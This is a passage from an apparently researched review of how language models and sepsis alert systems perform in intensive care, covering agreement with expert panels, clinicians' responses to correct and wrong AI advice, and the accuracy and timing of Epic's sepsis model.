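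Part of the slope would appear even if the models were no better informed about the clear questions than about the disputed ones. A model that answered like a randomly chosen panel member would match the majority 90% of the time when 90% of experts agree and 50% of the time when half of them do. On a disputed question, a mismatch may mean only that the model sided with a respectable minority. One oncologist reviewed the 40 questions on which at most two of the four models had matched the panel. He attributed the mismatch to missing evidence or poor reasoning on 18 questions, judged the models' choices defensible on 14, and thought they had made a good point on 8.

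On questions with two options, the models agreed with the panel 65.0% of the time, not significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On questions with five or more options, they agreed 42.6% of the time, compared with 18.8% expected from guessing. The conference chose its questions because the evidence was unclear, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform on clear cases.

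An intensive care evaluation provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (Klug, Burger and colleagues, 2026), eight specialists at a Swiss university hospital helped to create 200 questions and graded answers from Meditron-3, an open medical model. For each question, they chose the better of two answers and rated it on ten five-point scales. Scores were higher on every scale for questions on which the raters agreed closely, and raters disagreed less about answers that followed guidelines better. The work has not yet passed peer review.

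The raters here judged the model's answers rather than choosing a treatment themselves. Two doctors may agree on how to treat a patient but disagree about whether an answer is complete enough. Arithmetic also helps explain the result, because an average near 5 on a five-point scale requires almost everyone to give a high mark, whereas an average of 3 can come from a mixture of 1s and 5s. Raters therefore tend to agree on very good answers whether or not the case is clear. They showed only fair agreement on which of the two answers was better, with a kappa of 0.301.

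### Intensive care records and what happened next

Real records contain more detail than written cases, but they rarely show how many clinicians would have chosen each course of action. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer than most to providing this information. At a hospital in Shenzhen, three senior intensivists independently diagnosed 184 emergency intensive care patients, and their agreement on the main diagnosis had a kappa of 0.82. A wider group of specialists resolved disagreements, and the researchers excluded any patient whose diagnosis remained in dispute.

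Even on this set, the best of four models named the correct main diagnosis for only 64.1% of patients when given the full record. For the 39 patients with sepsis, the models' accuracy ranged from 43.6% to 59.0%. GPT-5.1 gave 48 of the 184 patients a diagnosis that the researchers classed as completely wrong about the cause or the organ system.

If most of these patients were clear cases, that is a high rate of serious error and supports the weaker form of the worry. Testing the strong form would require separate results for patients on whom the three intensivists agreed at once and for those whose cases needed the wider group.

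How clear a case seems also depends on when it is judged. The Shenzhen intensivists made one diagnosis from the first 24 hours of data and another from the whole stay, and the models received the same information at each stage. RealICU, another test set for intensive care, uses labels that senior physicians assigned in hindsight. Hindsight should make a label more accurate, but it can also make a disputed case seem clear. If a scan on the third day reveals a blood clot in the lungs, doctors who read the full record will agree on the diagnosis. On the first day, the same doctors might have disagreed, and many would have made the same mistake as a model that suggested pneumonia.

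MIMIC-DOS, a set of 1,000 intensive care records, tests language models against patients' outcomes rather than clinicians' opinions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, selected hours in which patients reported no pain and were not agitated, but had a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than five minutes. The models had to predict whether organ failure would worsen, defined as a rise of at least two points on the SOFA scale over the next 12 hours. Half of the patients worsened.

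Doctors may agree about some of these cases even though the signs and symptoms conflict. Many would worry about low blood pressure however calm the patient seemed, especially as the set includes lightly sedated patients. No clinicians judged the records, so nobody knows how many of the cases they would disagree about.

The models did about as well as guessing. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 51.6%, where 50% is chance. This measure averages the percentage of worsening patients and the percentage of stable patients that a model identifies correctly. One model, LLaDA, identified 94% of the patients who worsened, but only because it predicted worsening for nearly every patient. CARE, the researchers' own multi-step system, reached a balanced accuracy of 54.6%.

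Liu and colleagues also tested 200 records in which the bedside impression and the blood pressure were both worrying. The models should have done better on these records if conflicting evidence were the main difficulty, but the same three scored between 49.0% and 51.5%. CARE scored 56.5%, and the difference from its earlier result could easily be due to chance. The models failed to predict later outcomes in both groups, which isn't evidence that they make more mistakes where doctors agree. Random forests trained on 400 similar records reached only 60.7% on the main set, which suggests that no method could predict the outcome well from these data.

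### When a guideline and a doctor disagree

Researchers can use a guideline as the reference standard without convening a panel or waiting for the outcome, but doctors may still reject advice that follows it. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, combined a treatment model with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system recommended either high-flow oxygen through the nose or non-invasive ventilation, which pushes air in through a mask. Claude received the patient's data, clinical notes, the treatment model's suggestion and a summary of the guidelines.

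Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases, chosen to include difficult ones. They found that 19 of the 20 recommendations (95%) followed the guidelines, but they agreed overall with only 13 (65%). They therefore disagreed with at least six recommendations that followed the guidelines.

Some of those disagreements were over cases in which either treatment was reasonable. Individually, the three physicians agreed with 17, 14 and 15 of the recommendations. Other disagreements look more like clear errors. The reviewers mentioned patients who were vomiting blood or had an altered mental state, both of which can make a mask dangerous. The researchers had deliberately put little emphasis on such contraindications in the instructions because staff often need to check them at the bedside, and they planned to have clinicians go through a checklist instead. A model can therefore score highly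 for following guidelines and still make mistakes that doctors would find obvious, if the guideline summary leaves out the reasons not to treat.

The researchers used patients' outcomes as a third standard. Among patients for whom the system recommended high-flow oxygen, 46 of the 188 who received it (24%) later needed a breathing tube, compared with 9 of the 17 (53%) who received mask ventilation instead. As in the sepsis studies, this difference may not show that the recommendations were right, because whatever led doctors to treat those 17 patients differently may also explain why they did worse.

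### The results side by side

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things:

| Study | Models | Task | Reference standard | Direction of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, based on GPT-5 mini | Triage of 60 written cases | Three physicians using guidelines | Obvious errors on some clear cases; none on textbook emergencies |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, rerun | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | The same 60 cases | The same answers, with a physician's audit | Missed emergencies vary from 17% to 50% with the format |
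| Oseledchyk and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 | 81 breast cancer questions | Most popular expert vote | Better where experts agree |
| Klug and colleagues | Meditron-3 | 200 intensive care questions | Ratings by eight specialists | Better where raters agree |
| *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* | Qiyuan 3.0.1, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-32B | Diagnosis of 184 patients | Three intensivists, then a wider group | Many errors on agreed diagnoses; no comparison with disputed ones |
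| Liu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5, LLaDA2.1; CARE also uses GPT-5 | Predicting worse organ failure | Later SOFA score | Near chance whether or not the evidence conflicts |
| Lu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a treatment model | Choice of breathing support | Guidelines, physicians and outcomes | Follows guidelines more often than physicians agree |

Newer versions have replaced most of these models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, and the four models in the breast cancer study date from 2025. Researchers appear to have rerun only the triage cases on newer models, most of which now have successors too. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

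Newer models have not improved evenly on the triage cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran all 16 variants of each of the two emergency cases without test results on two later models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 7 of the 16 asthma variants, compared with 1 for ChatGPT Health, but in only 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis variants, compared with all 16 for ChatGPT Health.

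## Experiments in which clinicians receive correct and incorrect advice

A wrong recommendation harms a patient only if someone acts on it, and the model tests described so far did not include clinicians. Other experiments have given clinicians a mixture of right and wrong advice and recorded how they responded. Physicians in a simulated intensive care unit rejected most of the dangerous advice, but clinicians in experiments with written cases or medical images often followed wrong advice.

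### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 intensive care physicians treat patients with sepsis in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients, which made 228 trials. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw an AI's recommended doses, and chose again. The physician then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

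The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and each physician received four safe and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's view (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). That count is generous, because physicians had asked for help in 40% of trials before they saw any advice. But requests rose to 57% after unsafe advice, so some were a reaction to it.

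The researchers asked physicians whether they would stop the advice, as well as whether they agreed with it, because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. Physicians stopped about 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%) and 44 of the 152 safe ones (29%). The second figure matters as much as the first, because it means that about four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe. That proportion would probably be much higher in a hospital. If only 1% of a tool's advice were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did here, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones out of every 1,000 the tool made.

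Stopping a recommendation is also not the same as being unaffected by it. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice on each physician's own prescription:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A physician who starts at 0.10 µg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has an influence score of 0.2. Scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were further from what physicians had planned. A physician might therefore refuse to let a machine give a dose but still adjust their own dose towards it. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would offer some protection if a colleague were available.

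The physicians' first doses for the same patient varied widely, so the right dose was in dispute. But the researchers designed the unsafe doses to look wrong to most clinicians, and a panel of intensivists checked them. Doctors can disagree about how much norepinephrine to give and still agree that a particular dose is dangerous. The simulation is therefore good evidence of how physicians respond to obvious errors, and errors on clear cases are usually obvious, but it included no subtle errors for comparison.

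### Why the result may flatter human oversight

Physicians would probably catch fewer than 83% of unsafe recommendations at work. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have inflated the figure. The physicians were also under no time pressure, since the researchers planned about seven minutes per patient and the physicians had no other patients to attend to.

The procedure also encouraged physicians to scrutinize the advice. They had to commit to a dose before they saw it, and then say whether they would stop it. They knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively, and since a third of its advice was unsafe, they soon had reason to be wary. Staff who have used a reliable tool for months may check it less, as did the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment who had not yet seen their aid fail.

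Other features of the simulation may have made errors harder to spot. Intensive care doctors normally set a target for blood pressure and let the nurse adjust the dose, so prescribing an hourly dose was unfamiliar. The participants also could not watch the patient's response over time.

Colleagues can also influence the decision. In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the advice. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen, but it shows that a second person at the bedside is not always a safeguard.

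### What physicians looked at

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used the data in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* to study whether explanations help physicians recognise bad advice. The screen showed four explanations next to each recommendation: how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, how the dose would change the predicted risk of death, which five measurements mattered most, and which three past patients had influenced the AI most. In theory, a physician who doubted a dose could use these to find any flaw in the AI's reasoning.

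Festor and colleagues found that physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. Their eyes rested on it an average of 962 times, compared with 704 times for safe advice. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 looks for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. Physicians did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more often when the advice was unsafe.

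Physicians most likely recognised an unsafe dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen. This works when the recommended dose is absurd, but offers little protection when it is wrong but plausible. Physicians nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of each type of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at it, so a hospital cannot find out whether explanations help just by asking its staff.

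### Accepting part of the advice

The simulation made physicians either stop a recommendation or let it through, but clinicians with more freedom often do something in between. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 American intensive care clinicians the records of four real patients with sepsis. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat one patient unaided and three with advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, the system that learned doses from past records.

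The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients. The advice was therefore unusual, though not necessarily wrong. For two of the four patients, it matched what most of the study's attending physicians (the most senior doctors) chose without seeing it. Four patterns emerged:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
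| Ignore | 7 | It never affected a decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed it fully or decided alone |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least some part of it every time |

One negotiator, advised to start norepinephrine, planned to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work. Seniority did not explain the patterns, and both clinicians who relied on the AI were attending physicians.

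Clinicians deferred to the AI mostly when they were unsure. One of the three in the "consider" group followed the AI for a patient they felt ambivalent about, but rejected a norepinephrine dose for another patient without consideration. A negotiator would have tried fluids first but accepted vasopressors because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". Negotiators were also more willing to accept unexpected advice for stable patients than for deteriorating ones. The AI therefore had the most influence on decisions that clinicians considered open, where they would find it hardest to recognise an error.

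Clinicians' reactions could be very different when the advice contradicted something that seemed obvious. The AI told one clinician to start vasopressors in a patient without low blood pressure, the kind of advice Jeter and colleagues had warned about, and the clinician said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." This is only one remark, and the study did not measure whether that clinician used later advice less. Sivaraman and colleagues also found that clinicians tended to keep the same level of trust or scepticism whatever kind of patient they were treating. If that is typical, a clinician who loses faith over an obvious error will probably distrust the AI's advice for other kinds of patients too.

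Explanations had little visible effect on decisions here too. Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it showed which measurements had shaped its advice, but they chose its treatment about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Agreement with the majority of attending physicians was 63% without the AI and 50% with it. The study was too small to rule out chance, but if the drop is real, the advice led clinicians away from the usual treatment without leading most of them to the AI's choice. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the attending physicians' choice, only 6 fully matched the AI's.

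### When clinicians follow wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment, in which wrong advice made clinicians' diagnoses worse. The 457 hospital clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They saw a standard model's predictions for some cases and a deliberately biased model's predictions for others. One such bias was to rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

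Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The other conditions changed that figure as follows:

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations could have shown clinicians that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy lost, which could be due to chance. The biased model's advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model's advice raised it. If a tool behaved like the standard model for some patients and like the biased one for the rest, it would have to behave well for about 80% of them (11.3 / 14.2) for the gains to offset the losses. A clinician accuracy of 73% suggests that many of these cases were difficult, so the errors were probably harder to see than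 an extreme dose of norepinephrine.

Most similar experiments had the same result. Jackson, Brown and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, including Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026). Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in 9 of the 10 studies that measured its effect. Most of the 45 studies concerned diagnosis, usually from images, and only two took place in real clinical settings. The review left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which excluded many small studies of specialists.

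A second review sounds more encouraging. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that 121 of 140 studies reported positive results, such as better accuracy, faster work or greater acceptance. The two reviews are compatible, because a tool that is usually right can improve average performance and still mislead clinicians when it is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, reports a net benefit from the AI, but when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

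Clinicians may also follow advice that they trust less. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, with wrong advice in 11 of them. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted wrong advice 0.77 points less than correct advice, after adjustment for other factors, but they still accepted the wrong advice half the time (374 of 748 decisions). They learned after every case whether the advice had been correct, so they could see how unreliable the tool was.

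The 50% figure is a poor guide to intensive care because the cases concerned common complaints, nurses do not usually make diagnoses of this kind, and the researchers could not verify the participants' credentials. The result still shows why researchers should measure trust and reliance separately. Strong and colleagues found that only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust, mostly by asking people about it, and only 6 checked whether trust matched the AI's performance.

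### Which errors clinicians catch

| Study | Participants | Wrong advice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive care physicians | Extreme doses of fluid or vasopressor | Stopped 83% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Biased predictions about respiratory failure | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* | Radiographers and students | Wrong readings of images | Accuracy fell by 4.3% and 9.6% |
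| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians | Wrong diagnoses and recommendations | Accepted 50% |

The studies in the table differ in too many ways to show why their results vary, but the best result came from specialists who faced extreme errors in their own field. Expertise seems to help. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice, and one in which self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow it. Experts also tend to trust AI less in general, so they may reject some good advice along with the bad.

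There is little evidence that clinicians do better if they form their own answer before seeing the AI's, although this would give them something to compare it with. In the one study in Jackson and colleagues' review that varied the order, clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. The effect of confidence is clearer. In two studies, clinicians who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to switch to the AI's, which is sensible if the AI is right and harmful if it is wrong.

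Clinicians' beliefs about the tool may also matter. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* concludes that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. Its participants did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and the researchers suspect that the participants assumed it made no errors. By contrast, the physicians studied by Festor and colleagues knew that the AI in their study had passed only retrospective tests.

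Explanations of the AI's advice do not reliably help clinicians. Jackson and colleagues' review included 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance, of which 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found harm. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more damaging, apparently because they made it more convincing. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in it, as intended.

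### Whether visible errors are safer

If clinicians catch obvious errors but follow subtle ones, errors on clear cases may be safer. The two invented tools from earlier can help test this argument. Tool A makes 40 of its 120 errors on clear cases, and tool B makes 80 of its 120. This example assumes that clinicians let through 17% of the errors on clear cases, as physicians did with unsafe doses in Festor and colleagues' study, and 50% of the errors on disputed cases, the rate at which Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted wrong advice.

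| | Clear-case errors followed | Disputed-case errors followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Tool B | 14 | 20 | 34 |

On these assumptions, fewer of tool B's errors reach patients. The two rates come from very different experiments, so they only illustrate the reasoning. If tired or hurried clinicians followed half of all the errors, 60 would reach patients with either tool.

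The count also gives every error the same weight, regardless of the harm it does. When competent doctors disagree about a patient, the option marked wrong under the reference standard may do little harm, but withholding a vasopressor from someone in obvious shock could be fatal. At the rates above, tool B becomes the more dangerous tool once following an error on a clear case does about three times as much harm as following one on a disputed case, which is a plausible ratio in critical care.

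Errors that clinicians catch can also do harm. Physicians in the simulation already stopped 29% of safe recommendations, and a tool that regularly makes obvious mistakes might lead them to stop more. Strong and colleagues note that in some studies, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though its overall performance was no worse than expected. A single obvious error is safer than a subtle one if somebody is checking, but the effect of obvious errors on later decisions could outweigh that advantage.

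### The missing experiment

The size of that effect is still unknown. A limited search found no experiment that varied whether an AI's errors fell on clear or disputed clinical cases and then measured how much clinicians trusted or relied on it.

Choudhury and colleagues come closest to testing the theory. In an exploratory analysis, the gap between participants' trust in right and wrong advice was about 0.33 points smaller on cases they found harder. Wrong advice therefore reduced trust less on hard cases, as the theory predicts. However, participants rated each piece of advice before learning whether it was correct, so the ratings do not show how an error affected trust in the tool on later cases. The study also measured how difficult each participant found a case, rather than how much clinicians agreed about it, and did not randomly assign errors to easy or hard cases.

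*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* tracked how trust changed from one trial to the next, but did not measure whether pharmacists then used the tool differently. The researchers reduced the AI's accuracy from 98.5% to 79% so that participants would see enough mistakes, and they note that rarer errors might be more noticeable and affect trust differently. This limitation also applies to the other experiments in this section, in which between a third and a half of the advice was wrong.

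A direct test would need a panel of clinicians to judge a set of cases independently and sort them into clear and disputed ones. Two groups of intensive care staff would then use tools that made the same small number of errors, but one group's tool would err on clear cases and the other's on disputed cases. Afterwards, both groups would receive the same mixture of right and wrong advice on new patients, and the researchers would record which advice they accepted. Experiments outside medicine do not settle what such a test would find, because the results of Madhavan and colleagues conflict with those of Anthis and colleagues.

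## Alert systems in hospital use and what staff say about them

Sepsis alerts in American hospitals are wrong even more often than the advice clinicians received in the experiments. Most of the patients they flag do not have sepsis, and staff have to deal with the alerts on top of their other work. Hospitals are therefore a good place to see how clinicians treat a tool that often fails in front of them. It is harder to learn why clinicians react as they do, because nobody controls which patients the alerts get wrong.

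### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* dates the first adoptions to 2017 and notes that no formal system monitored the model's performance across hospitals. The model, a logistic regression, gives every patient a score from 0 to 100, recalculates it every 15 minutes, and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold.

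Wong, Otles and colleagues published the best-known independent test of the sepsis prediction model in 2021. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) summarise its results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The AUROC was only 0.63. At the test's alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

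Other tests of this first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Part of the spread comes from differences in how researchers define sepsis. Cull and colleagues (2023) used diagnosis codes and found 0.83.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports Epic's claims that studies in clinical settings found the model improved outcomes, and that a second version performs better. Cull and colleagues' study gives the first claim some support. The odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. But Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison is prone to bias. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will diagnose milder cases, and those patients are more likely to survive whether or not the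 alert helps them.

The second claim has better support. Epic released the second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own records. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of the new version, in which staff did not see the scores, at Mass General Brigham in Boston and found an AUROC of 0.89 over 198,494 visits.

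The 2021 results are therefore out of date for hospitals that have switched to the second version. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How many alerts for each true case

In the 2021 test, the model had a positive predictive value of 0.12, so it flagged about eight patients (1 / 0.12) for each one who had sepsis. It also missed two patients with sepsis for each one it correctly flagged.

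To compare hospitals, Wong and colleagues set the new version's threshold at each site so that it would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| High scores per score followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
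| High scores per score followed by sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The last two rows are much higher because the same patient can have a high score many times in a day. If every high score triggered an alert, staff would see 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

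The old version was worse on the same patients. At the same 60% sensitivity, it flagged 7 to 14 patients for each true case.

A model with an AUROC as high as 0.92 can still produce mostly false alarms because sepsis is uncommon. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had 1,850 sepsis cases among 103,818 visits. The model caught about 1,110 and missed 740. It also flagged about 4% of the 101,968 visits without sepsis, which amounts to roughly 4,000 false alarms, or nearly four for each correct one.

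Raising the threshold has limited benefit. In Boston, no threshold produced a positive predictive value above 50%, so at least half of the flagged patients did not have sepsis, even at the highest thresholds. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21.2% of all visits (about 42,000), and roughly one in nine flagged patients had sepsis.

We can't tell from these figures how many of the errors were on clear cases. An automatic rule classified patients as having sepsis based on orders for cultures and antibiotics together with signs of organ failure. Since physicians disagree so much about sepsis, many doctors would probably have diagnosed it in some of the patients whose alarms were counted as false. The results also depend on which definition of sepsis the rule uses. In Boston, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis under the international definition,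 6.8% under a definition based on Medicare's for quality reporting, and 5.9% under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's surveillance definition.

Some indirect evidence counts against the stronger worry that errors are more common where clinicians agree. Wong and colleagues found higher AUROCs at health systems where more sepsis began in the emergency department. They note that hospital-acquired sepsis tends to be more complex and harder to predict. If it is also harder for doctors to diagnose, the model does better on the clearer cases.

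The Boston results are less encouraging for intensive care. The model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues explain that nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal measurements, which makes patients hard to rank by risk. The AUROC could therefore fall even if each case was clear to the staff. An intensive care unit that relies on the overall AUROC of 0.89 will expect too much of the model.

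### Accuracy before treatment begins

An alert can be correct and still come too late to help. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model treats antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so the patient's score jumps and triggers an alert at 2:15. At 5:00 a blood test shows failing kidneys, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. In the records, the alert appears almost three hours early, even though it came 15 minutes after the doctor had ordered treatment.

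According to Wong and colleagues, one likely reason the first version performed poorly is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of timing in *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment*. Dutta and colleagues report that when that study counted only predictions made before treatment began, the first version's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47. That is no better than chance, so the model appeared unable to find patients whom doctors weren't already treating.

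Sepsis alerts that depend on doctors' orders should be least useful in clear cases, because doctors treat obvious sepsis at once and the alert can only come afterwards. The patients who remain untreated are mostly those whose sepsis is harder to recognise, and an alert could help them most.

The second version does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the doctor's first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. In Oregon the median was 3.4 hours, but at least a quarter of these patients had almost no warning.

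Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis, but leaving out scores recorded after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Another measure of accuracy rose in the same analysis, so the drop may reflect a change in the mix of patients rather than a weakness in the model.

Both studies use the timing of orders to infer when staff recognised the problem. A nurse may have been worried for hours before a doctor ordered anything, and the alert would then have given staff less new information than these figures suggest. The figures can also understate the alert's value, because the definition of sepsis includes only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If staff missed a case and never treated it, a correct alert would count as a false alarm.

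### How an alert fails on a clear case

When a patient is clearly seriously ill, an alert system can fail by missing the patient or by reporting what staff already know. A miss damages trust because it is so visible. A redundant alert is accurate and may do little harm on its own, but it takes up time and gives staff no reason to value the next alert. A system can also sound an alarm when staff can see another explanation for the measurements.

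No study reports how many of the patients the Epic model missed looked obviously ill, but one group excluded from an evaluation of the model probably did. The model's second version can't produce a reliable score in the first hour of a visit without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

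Many of these patients must have looked ill on arrival, since staff suspected an infection almost immediately. A missing alert does these patients little harm if treatment is already under way. It would matter more if staff began to find a missing alert reassuring.

UC Davis Health, in California, stopped using the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, partly because its alerts were redundant. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that with very sick patients "the nurses were catching it much faster." After a pilot that Beebe says lasted about a year, the hospital said the alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

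Beebe also described how the sensor could miss a patient whose condition was obvious to staff. The hospital had told nurses the sensor might help detect bleeding strokes early. But the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the sensor measures. By the time a stroke affects heart rate and breathing, she said, the patient may be dying.

Beebe also described a false alarm, which Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* relays from the Wall Street Journal. An alert indicated that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong, because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia, which can produce abnormal white blood cell counts that look like a sign of infection.

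Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, described a different kind of error to Scientific American. A sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, because her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, which might end up in her lungs. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

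The flag itself may have been right, since a patient with blood pressure that low could well have had sepsis. The danger came from the standard treatment attached to it. A hospital that checked only whether its alerts identified sepsis correctly would have recorded this one as a success. (This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case.)

### TREWS and the trouble with comparing confirmed alerts

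Wong and colleagues list the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) among the sepsis models with generally higher reported accuracy than the second version of Epic's model. In 2022, Henry, Adams and colleagues published a study of why clinicians adopted TREWS and how it affected the timing of treatment. The American Medical Association's article *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* summarises what appears to be the same study.

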